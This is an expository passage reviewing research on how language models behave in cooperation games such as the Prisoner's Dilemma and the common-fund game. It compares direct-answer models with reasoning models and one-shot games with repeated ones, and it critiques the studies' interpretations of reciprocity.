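Language models can write out their reasoning, so they seem to offer a more direct test of explicit reasoning about reciprocity. They learn to continue human text, and companies then train them further to give answers that people find helpful. "Reasoning models" also learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, took their title and one of their games from the Boston experiments on quick decisions. In this version of the common-fund game, each of the four players contributed either all of its 100 points or none. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write a 15-step chain of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

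They then compared four pairs of models in several games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could give up 100 points so that the other player received 200.

| Model that answers directly, and its reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's Dilemma: direct, reasoning | Common fund: direct, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
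| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, by between 3 and 98 percentage points. Reasoning can't be the only influence, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated after reasoning and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma without it.

Li and Shirado interpret the drop as a lack of social intelligence. They suggest that reasoning methods may favour selfishness because some originated in programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning models calculated that defecting earns more in a one-shot game. The instructions didn't specify whose points mattered, and described future interaction only as "uncertain". These results suggest that GPT-4o's generosity didn't come from calculation, but they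 don't show whether calculation would lead a model to cooperate when cooperating earns more points.

By 2026, newer models were defecting even without visible reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. In one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, including a version of Gemini that had to answer without reasoning. The researchers speculate that companies now train even their direct-answer models on text written by reasoning models. The instruction to maximise points probably mattered too. GPT-4o cooperated only about half the time in most of these games, compared with 95% in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma.

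### Language models in repeated games

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play the common-fund game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o almost always cooperated, while groups of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned less than a fifth as much. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions fell over time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models became free-riders in such games.

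With the stakes in Li and Shirado's one-shot game, a player loses 50 points by contributing and gains 150 if its three partners contribute. Permanent punishment can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. The models didn't know at first that the game would be repeated, but after each round the researchers told them they would play again with the same group. A good self-interested reasoner might then have seen a reason to cooperate, though it would also have needed some confidence that its three partners would do the same. o1's behaviour is thus some evidence that this model, released in 2024, didn't find reciprocity by reasoning.

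Tewolde and colleagues gave newer models a clearer opportunity to reciprocate. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could give up 1 point to give the other player 2, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Across four types of game, repetition raised average earnings from 7% to 59% of the way between universal defection and full cooperation. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, the figure reached 99%. In the one-shot games, this selection drove out the more cooperative models.

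The reasons models gave for their choices were most often about maximising their own points and playing an equilibrium. These reasons may not be what produced the choices, but they fit the behaviour, since most models defected when the game was played once and cooperated when it was repeated. This is the strongest evidence from language models that self-interested reasoning can be enough for cooperation.

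Raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to how often the models cooperated with a regular partner. A careful reasoner confident that its partner would reciprocate would cooperate at any chance above 50%, but one who was unsure should have become more willing as the chance rose, because the probability of reciprocation needed to justify cooperating falls from 43% to 11%. Testing chances below 50% would show whether the models calculate or just cooperate whenever a game is repeated.

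The models did worse when they changed partners every round and could see only the new partner's record. Their earnings then reached 32% of the way to the full-cooperation level, and only 23% when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and more when the game was likely to end soon, although neither pattern follows from self-interested reasoning.

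### When the last round is known

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models exactly how long each game would last. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% in the ninth and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated.

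Affonso compares Gemini's behaviour to the reputation-building in the model by Kreps and colleagues. But Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, including tit-for-tat, so a simpler calculation could explain Gemini's behaviour. With the payoffs in Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout.

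Affonso thinks Claude may have come to value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not have applied backward induction. Across all rounds, Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. If it followed the same pattern in the tenth round, it would have cooperated 57% of the time, given that about 60% of its opponents had just cooperated. This looks like a wish to return favours, which makes a player cooperate in a last round even when calculation gives it no reason to, but a rule copied from human text would produce the same behaviour.

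Differences in reasoning ability don't seem to explain why some models cooperated so much more than others, because their scores for strategic depth varied far less than their cooperation. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to how each company trains its models. Comparisons between large and small models are less reliable, however, because the larger models had only one trial against each opponent in each game, and many of the smaller ones also played against each other.

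The interpretation of a model's choices can also depend on what the researchers tell it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through fifteen rounds. The corrected version of the article points out that cooperating could be an equilibrium, because nobody had told the models when the game would end. An earlier version treated the cooperation as a departure from backward induction.

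The same model can behave very differently in different experiments. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when it answered without reasoning, whether it could see no earlier rounds or the last 80. In Affonso's games, where models wrote text while deciding, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 14% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 22% after a defection. Neither pattern is reciprocity, since the first would let any defector exploit the model and the second would reward partners for defecting.
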